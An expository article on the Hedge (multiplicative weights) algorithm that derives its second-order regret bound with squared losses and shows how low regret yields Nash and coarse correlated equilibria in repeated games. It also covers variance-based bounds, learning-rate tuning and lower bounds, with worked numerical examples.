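# The Hedge algorithm's regret bound with squared losses, and what its second-order term means for learning in games

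## Experts, regret and equilibrium

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is a rule for repeatedly choosing among the same options without knowing in advance which is good. It keeps a weight on each option, shrinks that weight exponentially in the option's losses, and picks options with probability proportional to their weights. It belongs to online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive one round at a time and the learner must act before seeing the next. Game theorists study Hedge because a player can follow it without knowing what the other players want, and because the average play of several such players approaches a form of equilibrium. How quickly that happens depends on a bound on Hedge's performance, particularly a term that grows with the squares of the losses.

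### A repeated decision

A learner faces N actions for T rounds. In round t it commits to a probability vector x_t, which has one entry x_t(i) for each action i. Only then does it see the loss vector ℓ_t, which lists what each action costs in that round. Its expected loss is the average of the actions' losses under its own probabilities:

⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ = x_t(1)ℓ_t(1) + … + x_t(N)ℓ_t(N).

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce the problem through a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have done so far, and he hopes to win nearly as much over the season as he would have by giving all the money to the luckiest friend. Much of the literature calls the actions "experts" because the original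 problem, as Seldin (2026) explains in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, has N advisers who give advice before each round. If the learner may follow only one adviser at a time, only the losses matter, whatever the advice says.

The learner in this setting has full-information feedback, meaning that after each round it sees the loss of every action, including those it did not play. Seldin gives the example of an investor, who can look up the day's return on every stock and work out how any other portfolio would have done. By contrast, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not learn how the others would have worked, and this limited feedback makes the problem considerably harder.

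Freund and Schapire assume only that each loss lies between 0 and 1. The losses can come from any source, even an adversary who chooses ℓ_t after seeing x_t. Some limit on their size is necessary. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, points out that an adversary free to choose the scale could make the losses smaller in every round, so that the learner would never recover from the first loss.

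Against such an adversary no learner can promise a small total loss, since every action might be bad in every round. The usual yardstick is therefore relative. The learner's regret is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i).

If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average regret R_T/T goes to zero, and in the long run the learner does as well per round as if it had played the best fixed action throughout. Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches actions at the right times may do better than any fixed action.

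### Why the learner must spread its probability

Any rule that puts all its probability on one action in each round can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This includes the obvious strategy of playing whichever action has the smallest total loss so far. Hazan's proof needs only two actions. The adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choice, so in each round it gives loss 1 to the action the learner is about to pick and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T. Exactly one action has loss 1 in each round, so the two actions' total losses add up to T, and the better action's total is at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2.

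A learner that puts probability 1/2 on each action loses only 1/2 per round against this adversary, so it has no regret when the two actions are equally bad. But a learner that never moves off 1/2 has high regret when one action is perfect. A learner needs to shift toward the better action gradually enough that an adversary cannot exploit the shift.

### The Hedge update

Hedge starts every action at weight 1. In each round it plays action i with probability equal to that action's share of the total weight, and afterwards it multiplies the weight by a factor that is smaller the larger the action's loss was:

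x_t(i) = W_t(i) / (W_t(1) + … + W_t(N)),  W_{t+1}(i) = W_t(i) · exp(−η ℓ_t(i)).

The positive number η is the learning rate. The factors multiply together, so x_t(i) is proportional to exp(−η × the total past loss of action i), and the order of the past losses does not matter. Freund and Schapire write each factor as β raised to the power of the loss, where β = exp(−η).

Two rounds with three actions show the mechanics. Take η = ln 2, about 0.69, so that a loss of 1 halves a weight.

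| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after round 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Loss in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight after round 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability in round 3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

The learner's expected loss is 2/3 in the first round and 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in the second, for a total of 17/12. The best fixed actions, 1 and 2, each have a total loss of 1, so the regret after two rounds is 5/12. The learner gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability in the third round because their total losses are equal.

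The learning rate sets how hard the learner reacts. When η is close to zero the probabilities hardly move and the learner wastes what it has seen. When η is very large nearly all the probability sits on the current leader, and the learner is back in the deterministic trap. Freund and Schapire show that for losses between 0 and 1, and with T known beforehand, a suitable choice keeps the regret below √(2T ln N) + ln N. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds that comes to about 217, or roughly 0.02 per round. (A finer bound, which replaces the number of rounds with a sum of squared losses, needs only that the losses be nonnegative.)

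The idea developed over about a decade. Littlestone and Warmuth studied yes-or-no predictions in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), a report that revised work from 1989 and appeared in a journal in 1994. Their algorithm takes a weighted vote among a pool of predictors and, when the vote is wrong, multiplies the weight of each mistaken predictor by a fixed factor below 1. They also showed that randomizing the vote improves the limiting mistake bound by a factor of two, the same factor that a deterministic learner loses in the two-action example. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalized both Weighted Majority and the Bayesian rule to a decision maker with a pool of strategies and a loss that depends on the decision and the state of nature. Freund and Schapire then dropped predictions and outcomes and kept only the loss vectors, which gave Hedge its present form. They derived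 the boosting algorithm AdaBoost from the same technique. They credit Blackwell and Hannan with the first algorithms that had similar guarantees in repeated games, in the 1950s, though those algorithms converged more slowly.

### When the losses come from other players

In a repeated game, each player's losses depend on the other players' choices instead of coming from an arbitrary adversary. Suppose that m players play the same game in every round, each with N actions (the numbers may differ between players, but using one letter keeps the formulas short). In round t, all players simultaneously choose mixed strategies, where player j's strategy x_t^j is a probability vector over its own actions. The entry for action a in player i's loss vector is the expected loss of a when every other player draws an action independently from its own mixed strategy. Under full-information feedback, player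 i sees this whole vector after the round.

In rock, paper, scissors, for example, Freund and Schapire give the learner loss 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a win. Against an opponent who plays rock and paper with probability 1/2 each, rock is equally likely to tie or lose, so its expected loss is 0.75. Paper ties or wins, so its expected loss is 0.25, while scissors loses to rock and beats paper, so its expected loss is 0.5. The learner's loss vector is therefore (0.75, 0.25, 0.5), and it changes only when the opponent's mixed strategy changes.

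A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's loss is the other's gain. Rock, paper, scissors becomes zero-sum if we subtract 1/2 from each player's losses, which doesn't change how any actions compare. General-sum games don't have this restriction, so the players may share some interests and conflict on others.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one mixed strategy per player such that no player can lower its expected loss by changing only its own strategy. Every finite game has at least one, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for two-player general-sum games, as Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) note in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*. Computer scientists take this as evidence that no efficient algorithm exists.

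A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the joint actions of all players. The actions may be correlated, as if a mediator drew a joint action and told each player its part. No player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others follow the mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are drawn independently. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out gains from deviations that a player chooses after hearing its own recommendation. Regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, so low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

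### From regret to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games

Let A be the matrix of player 1's losses in a two-player zero-sum game, with x_t the mixed strategy of player 1 and y_t that of player 2. Player 1 loses ⟨x_t, A y_t⟩ in round t and player 2 gains the same amount. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of their strategies over the T rounds. Because the loss is linear in each strategy, the total loss of a fixed action against y_1, …, y_T is T times its loss against ȳ. The two regrets are therefore

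R_T^1 = Σ_t ⟨x_t, A y_t⟩ − T · min_a (A ȳ)(a),

R_T^2 = T · max_b (Aᵀ x̄)(b) − Σ_t ⟨x_t, A y_t⟩.

When one adds them, the losses that the players actually incurred cancel. Dividing by T leaves

(R_T^1 + R_T^2)/T = max_b (Aᵀ x̄)(b) − min_a (A ȳ)(a).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies, which is what player 1 could gain by deviating from x̄ against ȳ plus what player 2 could gain by deviating from ȳ against x̄. Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most the sum of the two average regrets. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) state the result as this equality in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) contains a similar short proof. If both players run Hedge with ten actions for 10,000 rounds, then by the bound above their average strategies form an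 approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about 0.043 by deviating.

Only the sum of the regrets matters here. One player's regret may be large if the other's is correspondingly negative, but the sum is never below zero.

The same equality proves von Neumann's min-max theorem: in a zero-sum game, it makes no difference which player must reveal its mixed strategy first. If player 1 goes first, it can play x̄ and lose at most max_b (Aᵀ x̄)(b). If player 2 goes first, it can play ȳ and make player 1 lose at least min_a (A ȳ)(a). Hedge drives the difference between these two numbers to zero, so going first is not a disadvantage. Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) proves the theorem using multiplicative weights.

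### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium in any game

With more players, or without the zero-sum condition, the cancellation fails, and small regret does not in general bring the average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. A different average still works. Pick one of the T rounds uniformly at random, and let every player draw an action from the mixed strategy it used in that round. Call the resulting distribution over joint actions μ. Under μ, the expected loss of player i is its average loss over the rounds, (1/T) Σ_t ⟨x_t^i, ℓ_t^i⟩. If the player commits to a fixed action a instead, its expected loss is (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t^i(a). The most it can save by committing is the difference between the first quantity and the smallest value of the second, and that difference is R_T^i/T by the definition of regret. Hence

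largest gain from committing to a fixed action under μ = max_i R_T^i / T.

Ha (2026) gives this exact identity in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. The identity is more demanding than its zero-sum counterpart because it depends on the largest regret, so one player's negative regret cannot offset another's.

The distribution μ mixes the rounds' joint distributions, and it generally differs from the distribution the players would produce by drawing independently from their average strategies. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each loses 0 if both choose A, 1/2 if both choose B, and 1 if they choose differently. Both play A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Over an even number of rounds, each loses 1/4 per round on average, while a player who always played A would have lost 1/2, and one who always played B would have lost 3/4. Both regrets are therefore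 negative, and μ, which puts probability 1/2 on both playing A and 1/2 on both playing B, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player's average strategy puts probability 1/2 on each action. If the players drew independently from these strategies, they would choose differently half the time and lose 5/8 on average. Either could reduce its average loss to 1/2 by always playing A, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

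With either identity, a regret bound gives the number of rounds needed to reach a given error. With ten actions per player and regret of order √(T ln N), Hedge needs about 46,000 rounds to guarantee an error of 0.01, and a hundred times as many for 0.001. If every player's regret stayed below a fixed constant for any number of rounds, this tenfold reduction in error would take only ten times as many rounds. Optimistic Hedge, a variant that counts the latest loss vector twice, using it as a guess at the next one, comes close to that rate when all players use it.

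## One learner against any sequence of nonnegative losses

In a regret bound of order √(T ln N), every round counts equally, even one in which all the losses are close to zero. In the finer bound, each round counts according to the squares of its losses. This bound holds for a single learner facing any sequence of nonnegative losses, even one chosen by an adversary, and its proof uses only two elementary inequalities.

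Write ℓ_t² for the vector whose entry for action i is ℓ_t(i)², so that ⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩ is the average squared loss under the learner's own probabilities. The theorem, in the form that Hazan gives it, assumes that all losses are nonnegative and that η is any positive number. Then for every fixed action k, Hedge satisfies

Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ − Σ_t ℓ_t(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + η Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩.

If k is the best action in hindsight, the left-hand side is the regret R_T. The first term on the right comes from starting without knowing which action is good, and it does not grow with the number of rounds. The other is the second-order term, named according to a classification by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008) in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*. A zero-order bound depends only on the number of rounds and the largest possible loss, a first-order bound on a sum of losses,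 and a second-order bound on a sum of squared losses. They note that squares had long appeared in the middle of proofs, but as far as they knew, no earlier regret bound had kept them in the final result.

### The proof

The proof follows the total weight of all the actions, Φ_t = W_t(1) + … + W_t(N). Every action starts at weight 1, so Φ_1 = N. The total shrinks quickly when the learner loses a lot. But it can't fall below the weight of any single action, and an action with small total loss keeps most of its weight. This limits how much the learner can lose.

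One round of Hedge multiplies W_t(i) by exp(−η ℓ_t(i)). Since W_t(i) equals Φ_t x_t(i), the new total is

Φ_{t+1} = Φ_t Σ_i x_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)).

Now use the inequality e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z², which holds for all z ≥ 0, with z = η ℓ_t(i). Averaging over the actions gives

Φ_{t+1} ≤ Φ_t (1 − η⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ + η²⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩).

The inequality 1 + z ≤ e^z holds for every real z, because the line 1 + z touches the curve e^z at zero and the curve bends upward. It turns the bracket into an exponential:

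Φ_{t+1} ≤ Φ_t exp(−η⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ + η²⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩).

Applying this in every round, starting from Φ_1 = N, adds up the exponents:

Φ_{T+1} ≤ N exp(−η Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ + η² Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩).

For the comparison in the other direction, take any action k. Its final weight is exp(−η Σ_t ℓ_t(k)), and since all weights are positive, this is at most Φ_{T+1}. Putting the two bounds on Φ_{T+1} together and taking logarithms gives

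−η Σ_t ℓ_t(k) ≤ ln N − η Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ + η² Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩.

Dividing by η and rearranging gives the theorem. The ln N term appears because action k starts with 1/N of the total weight.

Seldin halves the second-order term by using the tighter inequality e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2, again for z ≥ 0. To check it, let d(z) be the right-hand side minus the left. Then d(0) = 0, and the derivative of d is e^(−z) − (1 − z), which the tangent-line inequality shows is never negative. So d rises from zero as z grows. The other steps go through unchanged, and the result is

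R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩.

The coefficient 1/2 in this step cannot be smaller, because e^(−z) is approximately 1 − z + z²/2 when z is close to zero.

### Where nonnegativity enters

The proof needs nonnegative losses only for the inequality for e^(−z). The function d increases along the whole real line, so it is negative for every z below zero, and Seldin's inequality fails for any negative loss. Hazan's version still holds for negative z down to about −1.79. At z = −1, e^(−z) is about 2.72 and 1 − z + z² is 3. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, use this to prove the bound with the full coefficient η under the weaker condition that η ℓ_t(i) ≥ −1 for every action and round.

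A negative loss is a reward, so the condition allows rewards of up to 1/η and puts no upper limit on losses. The asymmetry comes from the update, in which a huge loss can at worst reduce an action's weight to almost nothing, but a huge reward can multiply the weight without limit. An action with a tiny share can then suddenly make up most of the total weight, and no quadratic expression can bound that growth.

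A learner could instead add a constant to all the losses to make them nonnegative. This changes neither Hedge's probabilities nor its regret, but it increases the squared losses in the bound. A bound that uses the variance of the losses instead of their squares avoids this problem.

### What the second-order term charges for

The theorem puts no upper limit on the losses, because both quadratic inequalities hold for arbitrarily large z. This matters most to a learner that sees only the loss of the action it played, since its estimates of the other losses can be very large. The bound is useful only if η suits the scale of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 10 and dividing η by 10 leaves the learner's play unchanged and makes the regret and both terms of the bound ten times larger. If η stays the same, the learner reacts more strongly to larger losses, and at any given probabilities, a loss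 ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the second-order term.

Each action's loss is squared before the averaging. Suppose a learner puts probability 1/10 on an action with loss 3 and the rest on actions with loss 0. Its expected loss is 0.3, whose square is 0.09, but its average squared loss is 0.9. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only when every action the learner might play has the same loss.

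The weights in that average are the learner's own probabilities, so an action with a large loss adds little if the learner hardly plays it. An action with loss 10 adds 50 to the sum of squares if its probability is 1/2 and only 0.1 if its probability is 1/1000. The difference can grow over many rounds, as in an example with two actions and η = 0.5, where one action loses 1 in every round and the other never loses. Replacing the average squared loss by its maximum of 1 would give a bound that grows by 0.25 per round, to about 251 after 1,000 rounds. But under Hedge the probability of the bad action shrinks exponentially fast, and the sum of the average squared losses never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds are played. The bound with the factor 1/2 therefore stays below 1.8, and the regret itself stays below 1.65.

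By contrast, a large loss on an action that the learner plays nearly all the time adds almost its full square to the second-order sum. Alon and colleagues reduce this contribution by subtracting a suitable common amount from all the losses in a round. This replaces x_t(i)ℓ_t(i)² with x_t(i)(1 − x_t(i))ℓ_t(i)² for actions whose loss is at most 1/η, so those with probability close to 1 add very little. Their bound keeps the full coefficient η, so for a single action it improves on Seldin's only if the action's probability is above 1/2.

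Because the weights come from the learner's own play, nobody can work out the second-order term from the losses alone without also simulating the learner. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid this with a different rule, called prod, which multiplies the weight of action i by 1 − η ℓ_t(i) instead of exp(−η ℓ_t(i)). If every η ℓ_t(i) is at most 1/2, the loss of prod exceeds that of any action k by at most

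(ln N)/η + η Σ_t ℓ_t(k)².

In this bound, the squared losses are those of the comparison action. The bound differs from Hedge's because the two proofs use a quadratic approximation in different places. In Hedge, the weight of action k is an exact exponential, and the proof approximates the total weight. In prod, the total weight is multiplied by exactly 1 − η⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ in each round, so the proof only needs to approximate the weight of action k. If the best action has zero loss in every round, prod's second-order term is zero.

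### The same total loss in lumps of different sizes

In another example with two actions and η = 0.5, action 2 loses 1 in each of three rounds and action 1 never loses. Hedge plays action 2 with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.378 in the second and 0.269 in the third. Its expected loss is their sum, 1.146, which is also its regret because action 1 has no loss. Losses of 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the sum of the average squared losses is also 1.146. The first term of the bound is (ln 2)/0.5, or 1.386. The whole bound is 1.386 + 0.573 = 1.96 if the coefficient of the second term is η, and 1.67 if it is η/2.

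If action 2 instead loses 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, its total loss is the same, but all of it comes while Hedge still plays each action with probability 1/2, so the regret is 1.5. The average squared loss in that round is 9/2 = 4.5, about four times the previous sum. The bound rises to 3.64, or 2.51 with the factor of 1/2 on the squared-loss term. The table also includes a case where the same total is split into 300 losses of 0.01.

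| Losses of action 2 | Regret | Sum of average squared losses | Bound with η/2 | Bound with η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in each of 300 rounds | 0.985 | 0.010 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 in each of 3 rounds | 1.146 | 1.146 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 3 in one round | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.51 | 3.64 |

For a given total loss, the learner does best when the losses come in small pieces, because it can shift its probability between one piece and the next. In the bound, only the second-order term depends on how the total is divided.

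An exact account of the regret shows why. Define the charge for round t as

c_t = ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ − (1/η) ln(Φ_t/Φ_{t+1}).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the same quantity when they analyze learning rates that change over time. With a fixed rate, summing over the rounds gives

Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ = (1/η) ln(N/Φ_{T+1}) + Σ_t c_t.

The first part depends only on the actions' total losses, not on the order of the losses or the size of the pieces. It lies between the best action's total loss and that loss plus (ln N)/η, because Φ_{T+1} is at least the best action's weight and at most N times it. In all three rows of the table the final weights are 1 and e^(−1.5), so this part is 0.983. The rest of the regret comes from the charges, which total 0.002 for the 300 small losses, 0.163 for the three losses of 1 and 0.517 for the single lump.

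Each charge is at most (η/2)⟨x_t, ℓ_t²⟩, by the proof above. It is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So Hedge with a fixed learning rate, unlike some other learners, never has negative regret.

The bound overstates how much large losses add to the regret. After a loss of 1 in the example, the action's weight falls to 0.607 of what it was, close to the 0.625 given by 1 − z + z²/2. After a loss of 3, the weight falls to 0.223, but the same expression still gives 0.625, and Hazan's gives 1.75, which would mean the loss increased the weight. A single round cannot add more to the regret than the learner's expected loss in that round. That expected loss grows in proportion to the losses, while the bound grows with their squares. The bound is accurate when η times a typical loss is well below 1.

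### Choosing the learning rate

Lowering η increases (ln N)/η but reduces the second-order term. If the learner knows in advance an upper bound V on the sum of the average squared losses, setting η = √(2 ln N / V) makes the two terms equal when the sum is V, and the regret is at most √(2V ln N).

For losses between 0 and 1, each average squared loss is at most 1, so V = T will do. Setting η = √(2 ln N / T) gives

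R_T ≤ √(2T ln N).

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.021 and the bound is about 215. Hazan's version of the theorem, with its own best η, gives 2√(T ln N), or about 303. Using c times the best η multiplies the bound by (c + 1/c)/2, which is only 1.25 when η is double or half its best value.

For losses between 0 and 1, Seldin gets a still smaller constant from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials. The lemma limits c_t to η/8 whatever the losses are, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this √(T ln N / 2), or about 107 in the same example, which is half of the earlier bound. However, the new bound no longer depends on the squared losses, so a round in which every loss is 0.01 adds as much to it as a round in which half the actions lose 1.

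All of these rates depend on knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can restart Hedge at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with a rate suited to the length of the coming period. Seldin shows that this doubling trick keeps the regret below about 2.4√(T ln N) for every T. The gradually decreasing rate η_t = 2√(ln N / t) needs no restarts and gives a smaller bound of √(T ln N).

### When the best action loses little

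The √(T ln N) bound ignores the size of the losses, and a learner can do much better if some action is nearly perfect. Between 0 and 1 the square of a loss is at most the loss itself, so the average squared loss is at most the learner's expected loss. Write L for the learner's total expected loss and L* for the total loss of the best action. The theorem with the half becomes L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2)L, and moving the last term to the left gives the small-loss bound:

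(1 − η/2) L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η.

If one action never loses and η = 1, the learner's total loss is at most 2 ln N. With ten actions that is about 4.6, no matter how many rounds follow. For a general L*, minimizing the bound over η gives

R_T ≤ √(2L* ln N + (ln N)²) + ln N.

In the example with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, if the best action's total loss L* is 100, the best learning rate is about 0.19, roughly nine times √(2 ln N / T), and the regret is at most 24. In the worst case, L* is close to T, and the small-loss bound exceeds √(2T ln N) by only a term of order ln N.

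Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit Freund and Schapire with the first bound of this order for losses of one sign. Similar bounds for yes-or-no predictions are older. Randomized weighted majority multiplies an adviser's weight by 1 − ε after each mistake that adviser makes. For ε below 1/2, Hazan bounds the algorithm's expected number of mistakes by (1 + ε)L* + (ln N)/ε, where L* is the number of mistakes the best adviser makes.

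The tuned bound requires an estimate of L* beforehand, just as the earlier one requires T. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, restarting can remove this requirement but introduces an extra logarithmic factor in the smaller term, and a suitably changing learning rate avoids that factor too.

Replacing squared losses with losses loosens the bound when the losses vary in size. If losses can be as large as M, then ℓ² ≤ Mℓ, and the small-loss bound contains M L* instead of L*. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that a few outliers can raise M considerably while hardly affecting a sum of squares. Consider an action that loses 0.1 in 9,999 rounds and 10 in one round. Its total loss is about 1,010, so M L* is about 10,100, while the sum of its squared losses is only about 200. Since the regret bounds involve the square roots of these numbers, the second-order bound is about seven times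 smaller. The single loss of 10 still accounts for half of the sum of squares.

### Why no learner can do better in the worst case

For losses between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(T ln N). In the proof, each action's loss in each round is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of all other losses. Past losses then give no information about the next ones, so every learner has an expected total loss of T/2.

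The best action in hindsight does better, because regret compares the learner with whichever action turned out to be luckiest. As Seldin puts it, the competitor gets N tries at drawing a low total and the learner gets only one. An action's total loss is T/2 minus half of Z, where Z is the position after T steps of a random walk that moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The expected regret is therefore half the expected maximum of N independent walks. A single walk typically ends about √T from its starting point. The highest of N walks ends about √(2 ln N) times as far away when N and T are large, which makes the expected regret about

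(1/2) · √T · √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2).

This is an average over random sequences, so at least one fixed sequence gives the learner that much regret. The constant is the same as in the upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma, so for large N and T Hedge is as good as any learner can be in the worst case.

*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) turns this limit into an explicit inequality for every T of at least 7 and every N between 2 and e^(T/3). Its leading constant is right, but its correction terms are so large that the guaranteed regret is positive only once N reaches the tens of thousands. For small N, the expected maximum of the walks gives a better estimate. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this maximum is about 154, so every learner has an expected regret of about 77 against the coin flips, compared with Hedge's upper bound of 107. The gap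 is proportionally wider with two actions, where the expected regret is about 28 and the upper bound is about 59.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, close this gap for Hedge, though not for learners in general. They prove that for any even N and large T, Hedge's worst-case regret is at least √(T ln N / 2) at every fixed learning rate. For odd N, the bound is multiplied by √(1 − 1/N²). The best previous lower bound for Hedge was smaller than the upper bound by a factor of 2.35. Their adversary is deterministic, and its loss sequence has two phases.

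For most of the game, the adversary splits the actions into two equal halves and makes them lose 1 in alternate rounds, so all actions have equal total losses after each pair of rounds. In the first round of a pair, the learner loses 1/2. It then shifts probability toward the half that didn't lose, which is the half that loses next, so in the second round it loses slightly more than 1/2. The excess is about η/4 per pair, or ηT/8 over the whole game. During the last T^(3/4) rounds, a small fraction of the total, the adversary picks one action and makes all the others lose 1 in every round. Hedge starts this phase with equal probabilities and loses about (ln N)/η while moving its probability to the chosen action.

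The total regret is about ηT/8 + (ln N)/η, which matches the upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma, so a single sequence can make the learner incur both terms. A low learning rate leads to more regret in the final phase, and a high rate leads to more in the alternating phase. The second-order bound is looser here because the average squared loss in the alternating phase is about 1/2, which makes the term with η/2 about ηT/4, twice the actual regret from that phase.

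Changing the learning rate during the game doesn't solve the problem. Gravin and colleagues show that if the adversary picks the moment of the switch at random, even a learner who varies η arbitrarily from round to round has regret of at least two thirds of √(T ln N / 2). They also consider a game that ends after each round with a small probability δ, so that it lasts 1/δ rounds on average. For two actions, the order of the worst sequence is then reversed, so one action pulls ahead first and the alternation comes afterwards. The best fixed rate gives a regret of about 0.391/√δ.

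## Losses with a large common part or an unknown scale

Suppose that one of two actions loses 100 in every round, the other loses 101, and Hedge runs with η = 0.1. The average squared loss is above 10,000 in every round, so the squared-loss bound, even with the factor 1/2, grows by at least 500 per round and exceeds 500,000 after 1,000 rounds. Hedge's actual regret never exceeds 7.2. The bound is so loose because it squares the whole loss, including the 100 that both actions share, which has no effect on what Hedge does.

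### Removing the common part

Adding a constant to every loss in a round changes neither Hedge's probabilities nor its regret, because every weight shrinks by the same factor. This holds even if the constant differs from round to round. Hedge therefore plays the same way against losses of 100 and 101 as against 0 and 1, and the regret bound for losses of 0 and 1 holds in both cases. That bound is 7.29, of which 6.93 comes from (ln 2)/η.

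These constants appear only in the analysis, so we can choose them in hindsight. Write ℓ̄_t for the learner's expected loss ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues subtract ℓ̄_t from every loss, which makes the average squared loss as small as any constant can make it. What remains is the variance under x_t:

Var_t = Σ_i x_t(i) (ℓ_t(i) − ℓ̄_t)².

The subtraction makes some losses negative, so the proof for nonnegative losses no longer applies. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the inequality e^a ≤ 1 + a + (e − 2)a² instead, which holds when a is between −1 and 1. This requires a condition on the range: η times the difference between the largest and smallest loss in a round must be at most 1. Under that condition,

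R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + (e − 2) η Σ_t Var_t,

where e − 2 is about 0.72. For losses between 0 and 1, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, use the more precise coefficient (e^η − η − 1)/η, which is close to η/2 when η is small. In the example, the variances add up to only 5.13 however long the game lasts. The more precise bound is 7.20, and the regret is 7.18.

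### An exact identity for the regret

An exact identity lies behind all of these bounds. Hedge's update is

x_{t+1}(i) = x_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)) / Σ_j x_t(j) exp(−η ℓ_t(j)).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(η ℓ̄_t) replaces each loss with its difference from ℓ̄_t. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ℓ̄_t − ℓ_t(i) = [ln x_{t+1}(i) − ln x_t(i)]/η + c_t,

c_t = (1/η) ln Σ_j x_t(j) exp(−η(ℓ_t(j) − ℓ̄_t)).

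Here c_t is the same charge that explained why large lumps of loss cost more than small ones. When we sum over the rounds, all the logarithms cancel except the first and the last. The KL divergence between distributions p and q is Σ_j p(j) ln(p(j)/q(j)). If p puts all its probability on action i, this is −ln q(i), which we can write as KL(i, q). The regret against action i is therefore

Σ_t ℓ̄_t − Σ_t ℓ_t(i) = [KL(i, x_1) − KL(i, x_{T+1})]/η + Σ_t c_t.

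The identity holds for losses of any sign and size. Its first part measures how much closer Hedge has moved to action i, and is at most (ln N)/η because Hedge starts from equal probabilities. In the example, nearly all the probability is on action 1 after 1,000 rounds, so for that action the first part is 6.93 and the charges add 0.25. For action 2, KL(2, x_{T+1}) is about 100 and the identity gives a regret of −993, meaning that always playing action 2 would have given a total loss 993 higher than Hedge's. Averaging the identity over i extends it to any fixed mixed strategy, the form that applies to two Hedge players in a zero-sum game.

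The charges arise because Hedge updates its probabilities only at the end of each round. If the losses of a round built up gradually and Hedge updated continuously, probability would move to the better actions during the round, and the learner's rate of expected loss would fall at η times the current variance. The real learner incurs loss at the initial rate for the whole round. The charge is exactly the difference between the two learners' losses over the round. The gap between their rates of loss starts at zero and grows to about η Var_t by the end of the round, so it averages about (η/2) Var_t. In the first round of the example, the variance is 1/4 and the charge is 0.0125, while the squared-loss bound allows 505. A learner that updated continuously would have no charges, and its regret would stay below (ln N)/η for any η.

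Approximating the charge by (η/2) Var_t can fail badly when the range condition does not hold. Suppose that η = 1 and Hedge plays one action with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.001. If the first action then has loss 10 and the second has loss 0, the variance is slightly below 0.1, so (η/2) Var_t is about 0.05, but the charge is 3.13. The update raises the second action's probability from 0.1% to 96%, which is too large a change for a quadratic approximation to be accurate.

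### Learning rates that follow the losses

The best fixed learning rate depends on V_T, the sum of the variances over all rounds, which the learner doesn't know beforehand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore set the rate for each round from the variance so far:

η_t = min{1/E, 1.07 √(ln N / V_{t−1})},

where E is an upper limit on the range of the losses in any round. The learner applies the current rate to the total past losses. Its regret is at most 4√(V_T ln N) + 2E ln N + E/2.

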